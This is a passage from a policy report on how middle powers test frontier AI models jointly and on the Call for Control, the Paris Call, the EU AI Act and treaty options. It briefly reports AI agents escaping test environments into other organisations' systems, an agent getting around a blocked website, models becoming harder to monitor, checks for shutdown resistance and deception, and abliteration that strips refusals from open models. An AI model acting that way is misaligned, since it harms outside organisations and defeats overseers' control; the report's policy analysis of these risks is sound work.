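Members translated more than 6,000 prompts for the February exercise and found that a literal translation could change what a question tested. The Canadian team's Cantonese prompts were written for Hong Kong, but the team judged the answers by Canadian law and the culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had already expired in Canada, so the prompt no longer tested for misuse.

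Adapting a prompt to local life solves this problem, but the versions then no longer test exactly the same thing. For the July exercise, Kenya wrote fraud tasks that mentioned the mobile-money service M-Pesa. Singapore's Hindi version replaced it with Airtel Money, which an Indian user would find more natural. When testing agents, the testers also have to translate parts of the tools, and a tool may fail if they change a name in the task but not in the tool.

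A model can also look safer in a language because it is less capable in that language. The Canadian team found that agents that began a harmful task in English often finished it, while in Farsi they often completed only part of it because they could not operate the translated tools. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

However, translation does not explain all the differences. Vij and colleagues found that more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages reflected real differences in the model's answers rather than inconsistent marking.

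### Who marks the answers

Grading thousands of long answers by hand is slow, so evaluators increasingly use another AI model to do it. In the February exercise, the automated judge disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). It most often went wrong when a model gave a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned possible legal and ethical concerns but also explained what the test would require. The automated judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it.

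Agents were harder to mark because the judge had to follow a series of actions. The two judges used in July disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. They were usually more lenient than people but stricter in Mandarin, so an institute cannot correct for a judge's error by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. They disagreed about whether an agent should send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it, and some used the "not applicable" label more readily than others. Most languages in the February exercise had only a few reviewers. The English results were shared, but the July report gives the larger model's English pass rate as 57.1% in the Canadian section and 60% in the French section, and does not explain the difference.

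### What the members have agreed since

The San Diego meeting in December 2025 produced eight principles, which the Network published in February 2026. Under these principles, evaluators should decide beforehand what a test is for, set up the model to suit that purpose, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should check the quality of their results even on a small budget, report each evaluation separately, and state how uncertain the findings are. They should also consider different languages and cultures, and make the main conclusions clear to non-specialists.

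These principles would have prevented several of the problems above, but they are broad. The members left open which information evaluators should share, how flexible a common report template should be, and how to test a complete AI product rather than the model inside it. NIST, the American standards agency, called the consensus "preliminary" in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). NIST also said that its institute took part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", so the US government evidently wants to shape the common methods as well as have them.

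Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, said in April 2026 that the UK would publish in July best practice on evaluating models. The Network completed this more detailed guidance in time for its July meeting in Seoul, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Australia released it on 24 July in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

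The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the SQuAD2.0 problem. Under its guidance, evaluators should always mark different models' answers in the same way, but they may adapt the prompts to each model if they want to know the most it can do. They should develop those prompts on one set of questions and take the final score from another set they have not looked at, because otherwise the prompts may work only on that particular test. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70–80% of the questions for development and 20–30% for the final score.

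Under the guidance, evaluators should also check automated judges against a sample of human verdicts, keep full transcripts, and record the exact model version, settings and code. The company that hosts the model matters too, because the same model can have materially different capabilities with different providers.

The document covers much less than a government would need. It deals mainly with automated tests of what a model can do, and leaves out safeguard testing, agents, how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a human user. It therefore excludes the kind of test that might have given warning of the Medicare breach. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, although in 2024 the members named shared approaches to interpretation as one of their aims.

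Individual members have begun to fill some of these gaps. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives advice on testing complete products. France's institute recommends that evaluators with little money first ask which decision a test would inform, then start with light tests and go further only if they find something. After the Seoul meeting, the members planned to work on further guidance, particularly for agents.

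### Could one institute rely on another's result?

The exercises show that institutes from different countries can find and correct each other's mistakes. They support relying on another institute's work, but not on its headline figure alone. If Singapore had tested Llama by itself in November 2024, it might well have published a mathematics score more than six points too low. It found the error because two other teams had run the same test and all three opened their records.

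It was also an easy case, because the questions were public, each had a known answer, and anyone could download the model. The later exercises tested harder things, but the institutes mostly divided the work instead of repeating each other's tests. In the two language tests, Singapore ran the models and other members did the translation and marking. Japan and Australia did repeat the February tests in Japanese and Mandarin. But the Network has not yet shown that several institutes, working separately, would reach the same conclusion about whether an agent is safe.

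Whether a model passes also depends on how much risk a country accepts, so two governments could agree about everything in a test transcript and still reach different verdicts. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, notes that differing risk thresholds affected joint testing between Japan and the UK.

For a capability test with clear answers, a government could reasonably accept a foreign result if the institutes had agreed on the method beforehand, the full records were included, and its own staff reran a sample. Australia or Kenya could do this for much less than a complete evaluation would cost. For tests of agents and safeguards, the evidence so far supports treating a foreign result as a warning that more testing is needed, but not as grounds for clearing a model.

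Institutes are least willing to share records on the most dangerous capabilities. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible, but it would still withhold sensitive material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, cyber test data and details of successful jailbreaks. The UK institute may be the only middle-power member able to test some models before release, and even that access was subject to an American block until 11 October 2026, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. If the UK institute found that an unreleased model could help someone build a biological weapon, its partners would have good reason to act, but they might not be allowed to see the transcripts needed to check the finding.

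## What have middle powers promised one another?

Middle powers have promised to work together on testing frontier models, but they have not promised to make the tests mandatory. Most of what they have agreed is in two non-binding texts from the autumn of 2026. Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control on 21 September, and France hosted the signing of the Paris Call on 9 November.

Governments had talked about acting as a group for most of that year. At Davos in January, Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, urged middle powers to combine instead of competing for the favour of larger ones. In April, Liz Kendall said the UK would work with other middle powers on AI security. In June, the heads of several AI companies met G7 leaders at Évian and discussed a forum where democratic countries could develop standards for advanced models. OpenAI's Chris Lehane, quoted in Semafor's *AI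 CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, hoped such standards would help countries keep access to frontier models. He said Carney had compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries and central banks coordinate their rules without a treaty.

### The Call for Control

The Call for Control came together quickly. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, contacted Carney about a joint initiative, and Carney agreed within ten minutes, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Støre told Norwegian media that he was responding to concerns AI companies' representatives had expressed about their own systems. He and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched the text at UN headquarters in New York.

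*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains three requests from the leaders, one each to companies, governments and UN members. None of the requests comes with a deadline, budget or sanction.

The leaders want companies to develop safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, because a developer that adopts a rule to test every model before release can also drop it, as several developers did with their pledges to pause. Only a legislature can make testing compulsory, and the leaders did not promise to ask theirs to do so. They also want qualified evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks", but they define neither "qualified" nor "sufficient", so an institute could not rely on this wording to get a model with its safeguards switched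 off.

Governments and regional organisations should "further develop and coordinate" common standards and strengthen transparency, including through shared reports of serious incidents. They should also "ensure" that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. "Ensure" is the strongest verb in the text, but nobody offered to pay for this access, which matters most to countries that cannot afford an institute of their own.

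The leaders said UN members should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds, which they did not specify. They also seem to have had different institutions in mind. Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites under binding agreements (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). Carney has proposed a body for "technological stability", and his earlier comparison with the Financial Stability Board suggests something closer to a club of regulators. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, endorsed the idea of an institution in a statement (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026).

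Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that governments would still have to negotiate all the details, including when an institution should intervene. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the statement as "just a call to action", but also a promising sign that middle powers are building the networks they need.

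The Call still has some political value, because leaders who have publicly asked for mandatory testing will find it harder to oppose a law requiring it. Australia's Anthony Albanese signed it seven weeks before his government announced its plans for an AI safety regulator. But the Medicare breach is the more obvious reason for that decision, and the Call may have made little difference.

### The October meeting and Singapore's pilot

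Støre and Stubb reconvened the group online in late October. Leaders and ministers from 31 countries took part, according to the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul. Støre said they agreed that governments could not ignore warnings about the risks of AI. Experts from interested countries will look at ways to make AI use safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. This is the first practical step towards the institution in the Call's third request, although it involves only countries that volunteer, not the whole UN membership. Romania's foreign minister, Dan Neculăescu, offered Romanian expertise for thematic groups and for work on common standards.

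The most concrete proposal came from Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister. In a post on 28 October, quoted in The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, he suggested that interested countries start with a pilot on incident reporting. They would develop and test secure ways to share information about serious failures and near misses. Wong drew on the example of international aviation, where investigators study near misses to prevent accidents. The pilot would let participants find out what works and build trust before attempting a wider framework.

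A pilot would suit this group well because it needs no treaty or new institution, and a few countries could begin without waiting for the rest. It would also help with testing, since an institute that learns how an agent got around a blocked website can test other agents on the same obstacle.

Wong wants to collect lessons from governments, businesses and other organisations that use frontier models. Countries could therefore gather some reports without the developers' help, but they would miss incidents that victims do not notice themselves, such as the Medicare breach. To cover those, the pilot would also need reports from developers, which Wong's post did not propose to make mandatory.

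### The Paris Call

French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the November meeting at the Élysée Palace, with many participants joining by video. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists the leaders of eight other countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom), the US Treasury secretary, the UN, the OECD and seven companies. The EU had no official representative, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, although it sets common rules for three of the countries that signed.

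ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported that the French presidency presented the text as the first declaration to bring together commitments from AI companies for a coordinated international response. Companies had already made safety promises at Seoul two years earlier, but in a document of their own. The claim is true only in the narrow sense that governments and developers signed the same document in Paris.

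The French government calls the text the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The full wording also appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). No clause has a deadline, a budget, a sanction or a measurable threshold. The clauses differ mainly in who makes the promise and how firmly.

| Subject | Who undertakes it | Strength of the wording | What the wording leaves open |
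|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management | Policymakers, researchers and developers | Firm: "are committed to establishing" | Which tests, and who writes them |
| Work through the Network | All signatories | Mixed: committed to technical cooperation, but only "recognize the role" of networks | What the Network should do |
| Publication of findings | All signatories | Firm: "agree to publish" non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | What counts as sensitive, and who runs the repository |
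| Compliance with safety standards | All signatories | Firm: "commit to ensure strict compliance" | What happens where national authorities have no standard |
| Liability for large-scale damage | Policymakers | Weak: "recognize the need" for clear legal frameworks | Whether anyone will change the law |
| Disclosure of capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | Firm: "commit to disclose" | To whom, when and in how much detail |
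| Independent evaluation | Developers | Qualified: support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Whether evaluators get any new access |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | Firm: "commit to implement" | When a developer must use them |
| Removal of safeguards from open models | Developers | Weak: "acknowledge the risk" | What they will do about it |
| Internal governance | Developers | Mixed: "committed to working on" a clear structure with independent oversight | What would count as independent |
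| Incident reports and alerts | All signatories | Mixed: committed to sharing information, but only "recognize the value" of stronger arrangements | What is serious, and how quickly to report it |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Policymakers | Firm: "commit to offer" secure and confidential channels | When the channels will open |

The promise on shutdown mechanisms goes furthest beyond current concerns about released products, because it also covers training and internal use. This improves on tests tied to release, which might have come too late to prevent the Medicare breach. But developers promised only to have such a mechanism, and a company cannot shut down a model over a problem it has not noticed. The promise also covers only operations within a developer's control. Once a developer releases a model's weights, other people can run copies that the developer cannot stop. They can also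 alter those copies to stop them refusing harmful requests, a technique known as abliteration.

The wording on independent evaluation is much weaker. Developers promise to support it only where appropriate and proportionate, and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The last condition favours countries that already have access. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements with the UK's institute and can keep this promise by continuing to honour them. If Norway or Bahrain asked for the same access, a company could probably refuse without breaking the promise.

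The signatories of the Call for Control wanted mandatory testing before deployment and a possible international institution. The Paris Call contains neither, and its signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents. Five governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) signed both texts within seven weeks, the stronger one first. The Paris Call is probably weaker because it needed the agreement of the companies it covers and of governments that had not signed the Call for Control.

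The press made some of the Paris promises sound firmer than they are. ABC Color, for example, reported that policymakers had committed to clarifying who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. In the text, they only recognise the need for laws that would clarify this.

Publishing test findings would be the most useful of these promises for countries that cannot run their own tests. A standard format would let them compare models. The signatories suggest that the repository could also hold benchmarking tools and red-teaming protocols (instructions for attacking a model to find its weaknesses). However, the text particularly emphasizes cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the fields in which institutes are least willing to share their findings.

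The clause on strict compliance applies to safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". Most middle powers have none for frontier models, but if Canada adopted one, the companies that signed in Paris would already have promised to follow it. The clause would also cover a standard written elsewhere if Canada recognised it.

### Criticism and support

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement. The article also notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The declaration's text supports both points, since a developer could implement a shutdown mechanism, publish a list of known risks, and still release a model that every signatory government considered too dangerous.

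Supporters defended the agreement on other grounds in statements after the meeting, though they were not replying to CeSIA. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) summarises three of these statements. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered the expertise of the UK AI Security Institute and intended to put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, wanted countries to share more information on assessing risks, but stressed that they could oversee models in different ways. Stubb welcomed having company leaders in the discussion.

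Takaichi's statement helps explain why the text is so loose. Governments that disagree about regulation can all sign a promise to compare test results, but far fewer would sign a common limit on risk. The Network's joint tests showed that technical cooperation is useful even without penalties. But CeSIA's objection still applies, because institutes can improve their tests indefinitely without any developer having to act on the results.

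### Who has signed

Both texts stayed open to new signatories, so the totals depend on the date. They also depend on whether a source counts countries or people.

| Date in 2026 | Text | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Call for Control | 22 people, from 20 countries and the European Commission | President of the Republic of Finland |
| 22 September | Call for Control | 21 countries and the European Commission | Stanciuc |
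| 28 October | Call for Control | 30 countries: 21 at first and nine soon afterwards | The Independent Singapore |
| 9 November, at launch | Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Stanciuc |
| 10 November | Paris Call | Nine countries and nine companies | Government of the Netherlands |
| 23 November | Paris Call | 18 leaders | Macron's own claim |

The figure of 21 for the Call for Control probably comes from counting Finland twice, because both its president and its prime minister signed. The figure of 31 countries for the October meeting is the number of participants, not signatories.

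The first six countries to sign the Paris Call were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. All three took part in the meeting and probably signed after the first list went out, although the Dutch government dates every signature 9 November. The Dutch list of companies omits Japan's Sakana AI, which Stanciuc includes. Neither list includes Google or Meta.

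The United Kingdom, France and Japan had not signed the Call for Control by 22 September, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). All three were on the Paris list of 10 November, which matters for testing because they have institutes in the Network. Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission, which also belong to the Network, had signed the Call in September but were missing from the Paris list. Canada was the only Network member on both of these early lists. Every member except South Korea and the United States supported at least one of the two texts.

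Macron has since proposed making the Paris principles a condition of market access. The text that developers signed sets no consequence for ignoring the principles, but under his proposal those who did so would lose market access.

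## What does the law in middle powers already require?

Macron's plan to make the Paris principles a condition of market access would need the backing of domestic law. Outside the EU, middle powers have very few laws that apply to the companies that build frontier models. Their governments have mostly produced guidance, strategies and bills that have not become law.

### A survey of twenty jurisdictions

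The most detailed evidence comes from a survey by Schwab and colleagues, a working paper from August 2026 with data up to 30 July. It covers the EU and nineteen countries: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The researchers chose them partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, and warn against generalising to other countries.

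Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' guidance. They kept documents that defined general-purpose AI (models that can perform many kinds of task, whether or not they are at the frontier) or a type of it, such as generative AI, and documents that dealt with risks specific to these models. From each document they extracted provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. If a completed search found nothing in an area, they recorded an absence. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

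The 101 documents contain 382 provisions. Sixteen jurisdictions cover at least three of the four areas, which suggests broad agreement on what needs governing. But only 85 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of those 85, and about half the jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. Chile is one of the sixteen only because of a bill that has been before its legislature since 2024.

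Provisions on evaluation have even less legal force. Of the 136, six are binding, and only four of those require an evaluation. The paper's detailed findings include Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a duty on model developers to evaluate, so the abstract slightly overstates the case when it says only the EU imposes one. The South Korean government has postponed enforcement.

The non-binding provisions are not much help for designing a common test. Of the 136 evaluation provisions, 90 involve self-assessment and only 30 allow for an independent third party. Most provisions name a type of test but give no benchmark, threshold or definition of failure. Only two documents, the EU's Code of Practice and the UK institute's account of its own approach, mention testing how much a model adds to what a user could already do. Evaluators need that comparison to judge whether a model would help someone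 make a weapon.

The survey covers written rules, and practice can differ. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japan's lack of binding provisions understates the pressure on them. The researchers also based their categories partly on EU law, which helps explain why the EU covers them most completely.

### How the EU's rules work

The EU's AI Act is the only general AI law in the survey that is binding in all four areas. Its strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the authorities can designate other models as having systemic risk.

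Developers of all general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model carries systemic risk, its developer must also:

- evaluate it, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse it);
- assess and reduce the risks;
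- protect the model against cyberattacks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

These risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers must report incidents "without undue delay", but the Act sets no fixed deadline. If a company took twelve weeks to report an incident, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach, the Commission would have to argue that the delay was undue.

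These duties on model developers took effect on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. They still apply, although the EU has since postponed other parts of the Act. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the delay concerns high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

The Act does not require the evaluator to be independent, so a developer can test its own model. The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out how developers can show that they comply with the Act, including through external evaluations. Its chapter on safety and security describes the risks in more detail than the Act does and sets staged deadlines for reporting incidents. The chapter also defines a near miss, but the AI Office may hear of one only if the developer decides that the near miss seriously undermines the case for considering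 the model safe.

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not create a legal presumption that they comply, and it does not bind other companies. According to the European Commission, the AI Office has been working with experts on how independent and how well qualified external evaluators must be. The Call for Control left both questions open, so other governments could use the answers.

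### What the Commission can demand

Until August 2026, EU officials could examine a model only if its developer agreed. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was already discussing access with the Commission, while Anthropic was harder to persuade. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that from August developers would have to answer information requests and, where necessary, provide access to their models (Agence Europe).

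Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand documents and other information from developers. It can evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft procedural rules that would require developers to provide access promptly and effectively, and would let the Commission order urgent interim measures.

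The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, can restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers cover the supervision of models already on the market, and developers do not need the Commission's approval before release. The EU therefore has a condition for market access, but not the compulsory independent testing before deployment that signatories of the Call for Control wanted.

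### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The office asked leading developers about safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. According to Nemko Digital, a certification firm, the safety questions covered the access that developers gave outside evaluators and what the developers did with the findings. The office sent a separate set of requests to more than thirty companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

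The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*).

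In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. At that point the Commission had not penalized either company under the Act.

The companies could argue that the law does not cover these incidents. Some legal experts think it applies only to models already on the market, and the agents were still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the EU could act on a breach like the Medicare one in Europe, but only after it had happened. KultureGeek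 notes that developers must also assess risks from developing their models, which may give the Commission a stronger argument.

The Commission also has to show that it can check what developers tell it. Agence Europe reported earlier in 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office was due to gain 38 more people when enforcement began, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7. The Commission is building secure environments where it can test models itself. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, campaigners and researchers urged the EU to expand this work because its most demanding rules still rely on developers' own declarations.

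### Six countries compared

The table is based mainly on Schwab and colleagues' data to 30 July 2026, with details of Korean enforcement from The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The survey excluded defence and national-security law, so a government marked "None found" may still have powers under those laws.

| Country | Binding testing or risk duty on frontier developers | AI institute | Power to demand access to a model | Power to stop a release |
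|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes, for a narrow class of models | Yes | Can investigate violations, but not during the grace period | Corrective orders, then small fines |
| Japan | No | Yes | Only as a customer, through procurement rules | Can refuse to buy |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes | None; developers choose which models to submit | None found |
| Canada | No | Yes | None found | None found |
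| Australia | No; the government plans a law for 2027 | Yes | None yet; planned for the new regulator | None found |
| Singapore | No | Yes | None found | None found |

South Korea's law comes closest to the EU's. It took effect on 22 January 2026 and includes safety duties for "high-performance" AI. A model in this class must have been trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and must also meet criteria for how advanced it is and how severe its risks are. In January the government believed no model in the world met the criteria, but developers have released more powerful models since.

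The Korean government also promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it would not investigate or penalise companies. After that, it can fine a company that ignores a corrective order up to 30 million won (about $20,300), which is trivial for a frontier developer. The requirement for large foreign companies to appoint a local representative may be more useful. OpenAI and Google both met the criteria in January, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026), so Korean officials should have someone in the country to send their demands to.

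The UK, by contrast, has an experienced institute that can find a dangerous flaw in a model but has no legal power to make the company fix it. Schwab and colleagues found twelve binding British provisions on general-purpose AI, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none applies to a model's developer. Canada's institute also has no enforcement powers, and a Canadian expert consulted by the researchers did not expect a general AI law.

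Singapore publishes detailed testing methods, but using them is voluntary. Some of Australia's most relevant tests come from New South Wales, where state agencies must check whether an AI system resists shutdown or shows signs of deception. These checks protect the agencies' own projects, but they put no duty on a developer whose AI agent attacks a government website from outside.

### What a country can change on its own

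A country can require incident reports without an international agreement. Its law would have to specify who receives the reports, which incidents must be reported, how soon reports are due and what happens to a company that fails to report. Schwab and colleagues found that most existing reporting provisions lack at least one of these. They found no binding duty outside the EU for any developer to report serious AI incidents.

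Governments can sometimes use a reporting system they already have. India's cybersecurity agency has added AI-assisted attacks to the events that organisations must report within six hours. But existing reporting rules were often written for other problems, so a financial regulator may hear about an AI failure only if it causes fraud or an outage.

A parliament could give its institute the right to request a model, or require the institute to pass serious findings to a regulator that can act on them. The UK would gain much from this because it already has the evaluators. Countries could also require developers to share their risk assessments. Fewer than a quarter of the survey's risk-assessment provisions require anyone to give the results to a named authority.

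A country could pass laws in all three areas without first agreeing with its neighbours on how much risk to accept, though foreign developers might not obey the laws.

### Where an agreement would have no law to build on

Common limits on dangerous capabilities would be much harder to introduce. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions, 90 on how people use AI and only 24 on what a model can do. Only one prohibition covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive cyber capabilities. No prohibition sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

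If twenty governments agreed to keep a model off the market when it scored above a certain level on a bioweapons test, almost all of them would need a new law to carry out the agreement. The EU could try to use its existing powers to restrict or recall the model, but it has not specified what score would be too high.

The countries would also have to agree on which models to test. Of the seventeen jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI or a type of it, fifteen define it by describing the technology or what it produces. Only the EU and South Korea add a measurable threshold and a power to designate models. These two could bring their rules closer by changing a threshold. Currently, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's strictest rules but outside South Korea's. Most other countries would first have to decide that their laws should single out the most capable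 models.

Some countries may prefer to rely on another country's law. Switzerland has no binding rules of its own on general-purpose AI, and experts consulted for the survey attributed this to the reach of the EU's AI Act. Relying on the Act saves effort, but the powers to demand information and evaluate models belong to the European Commission, which acts through its AI Office, so the Swiss government cannot use them.

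No country in the survey has a body that collects incident reports from different developers and looks for common failures. Each existing duty requires a single organisation to report on what it controls. If AI agents from three companies got around the same kind of safeguard in three countries, no authority would be responsible for noticing the pattern. Singapore's proposed pilot on incident reporting could start to fill that gap.

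## Would a treaty work better than a non-binding agreement?

A national law can make developers accept tests, but a later government can repeal it, and a neighbouring country can set easier tests. A treaty is meant to deal with both problems. Countries can decide whether an agreement is binding separately from who joins it, since six countries can sign a treaty and a hundred can sign a non-binding declaration.

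The case for a treaty on testing rests on four claims:

- binding duties survive a change of government;
- breaking them costs a country more than breaking a promise;
- a treaty can justify powers of inspection that no government would grant informally;
- each member can be more confident that its rivals are keeping to the rules.

All four are partly true, but much of the benefit would come from a treaty's terms and the national laws that implement it, rather than from its being legally binding.

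### Changes of government

Non-binding promises on AI have not lasted well. The Seoul ministers' work on risk thresholds lapsed within nine months, and several developers have weakened their pledges to pause. Under a treaty, a new government that disliked the tests would have to keep requiring them until it formally withdrew.

One objection to a treaty is that countries can easily withdraw. The United States, for example, has left the Paris climate agreement twice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces, climate and the ozone layer. None of them has specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit terms mainly cover what happens when one country wants to leave before the treaty's goal has been met.

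Most withdrawal clauses include a notice period. For a treaty limiting the computing power used to train AI, Finke recommends four months, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the treaty suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up, members would need to be free to respond in that time. Four months is shorter than the notice period in roughly 70% of 86 international agreements analysed in earlier research.

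A testing treaty could have a much longer notice period, because its members could keep developing AI while it was in force. A year's notice would give the other members time to decide whether to keep accepting the departing country's test results, and an election might take place in the meantime. Negotiators could also leave out the withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, a country normally can't leave a treaty without one unless the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies it. But fewer governments would join a treaty like that, and Finke warns that a country with no plausible way out is more likely to break the rules.

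A domestic testing law offers much of the same protection as a treaty, because a new government needs a parliamentary majority to repeal it. With a treaty in place, repeal would also breach an obligation to other countries. That would probably deter a government that was indifferent to testing more than it would deter one that had campaigned against it.

### The cost of a breach

A government would be the party most likely to cheat on a testing treaty. It might never pass the required law, or it might waive the tests for a company whose data centre it wanted. A developer that avoided a test would be breaking national law and would face a penalty under it, as developers already can in the EU.

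When a government breaks a treaty, the other members can hold it legally responsible, which they can't do when it breaks a declaration. In practice they may do little more than complain. Finke mentions sanctions and referral to the UN Security Council as possible responses to a breach of a treaty limiting AI development, but assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputation. Few governments would impose sanctions on Norway for failing to test a model. Reputation also gives countries a reason to keep non-binding promises, so the difference between a treaty and a non-binding agreement is one of degree.

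Members could discourage breaches by tying benefits to compliance. For example, they could stop sharing results with a country that waived its tests, or stop accepting its institute's reports. This is a good answer to the complaint that treaties have weak sanctions, but it is not much of an argument for a treaty in particular, because countries could put the same arrangement in a memorandum.

Making a vague obligation binding also does little, because a duty to take "appropriate measures", for example, is very hard to breach. A non-binding text with a named test, a deadline and a published list of who has complied might put more pressure on governments.

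### Inspection and reassurance

Supporters of inspections often cite nuclear weapons as an example. Countries gave the International Atomic Energy Agency a level of access that Finke calls unprecedented for a voluntary agreement. Finke attributes this to a strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk, and notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at at least one in three. That fear came before the inspections, so negotiating a treaty is unlikely to create a similar fear of AI in governments that do not yet have it.

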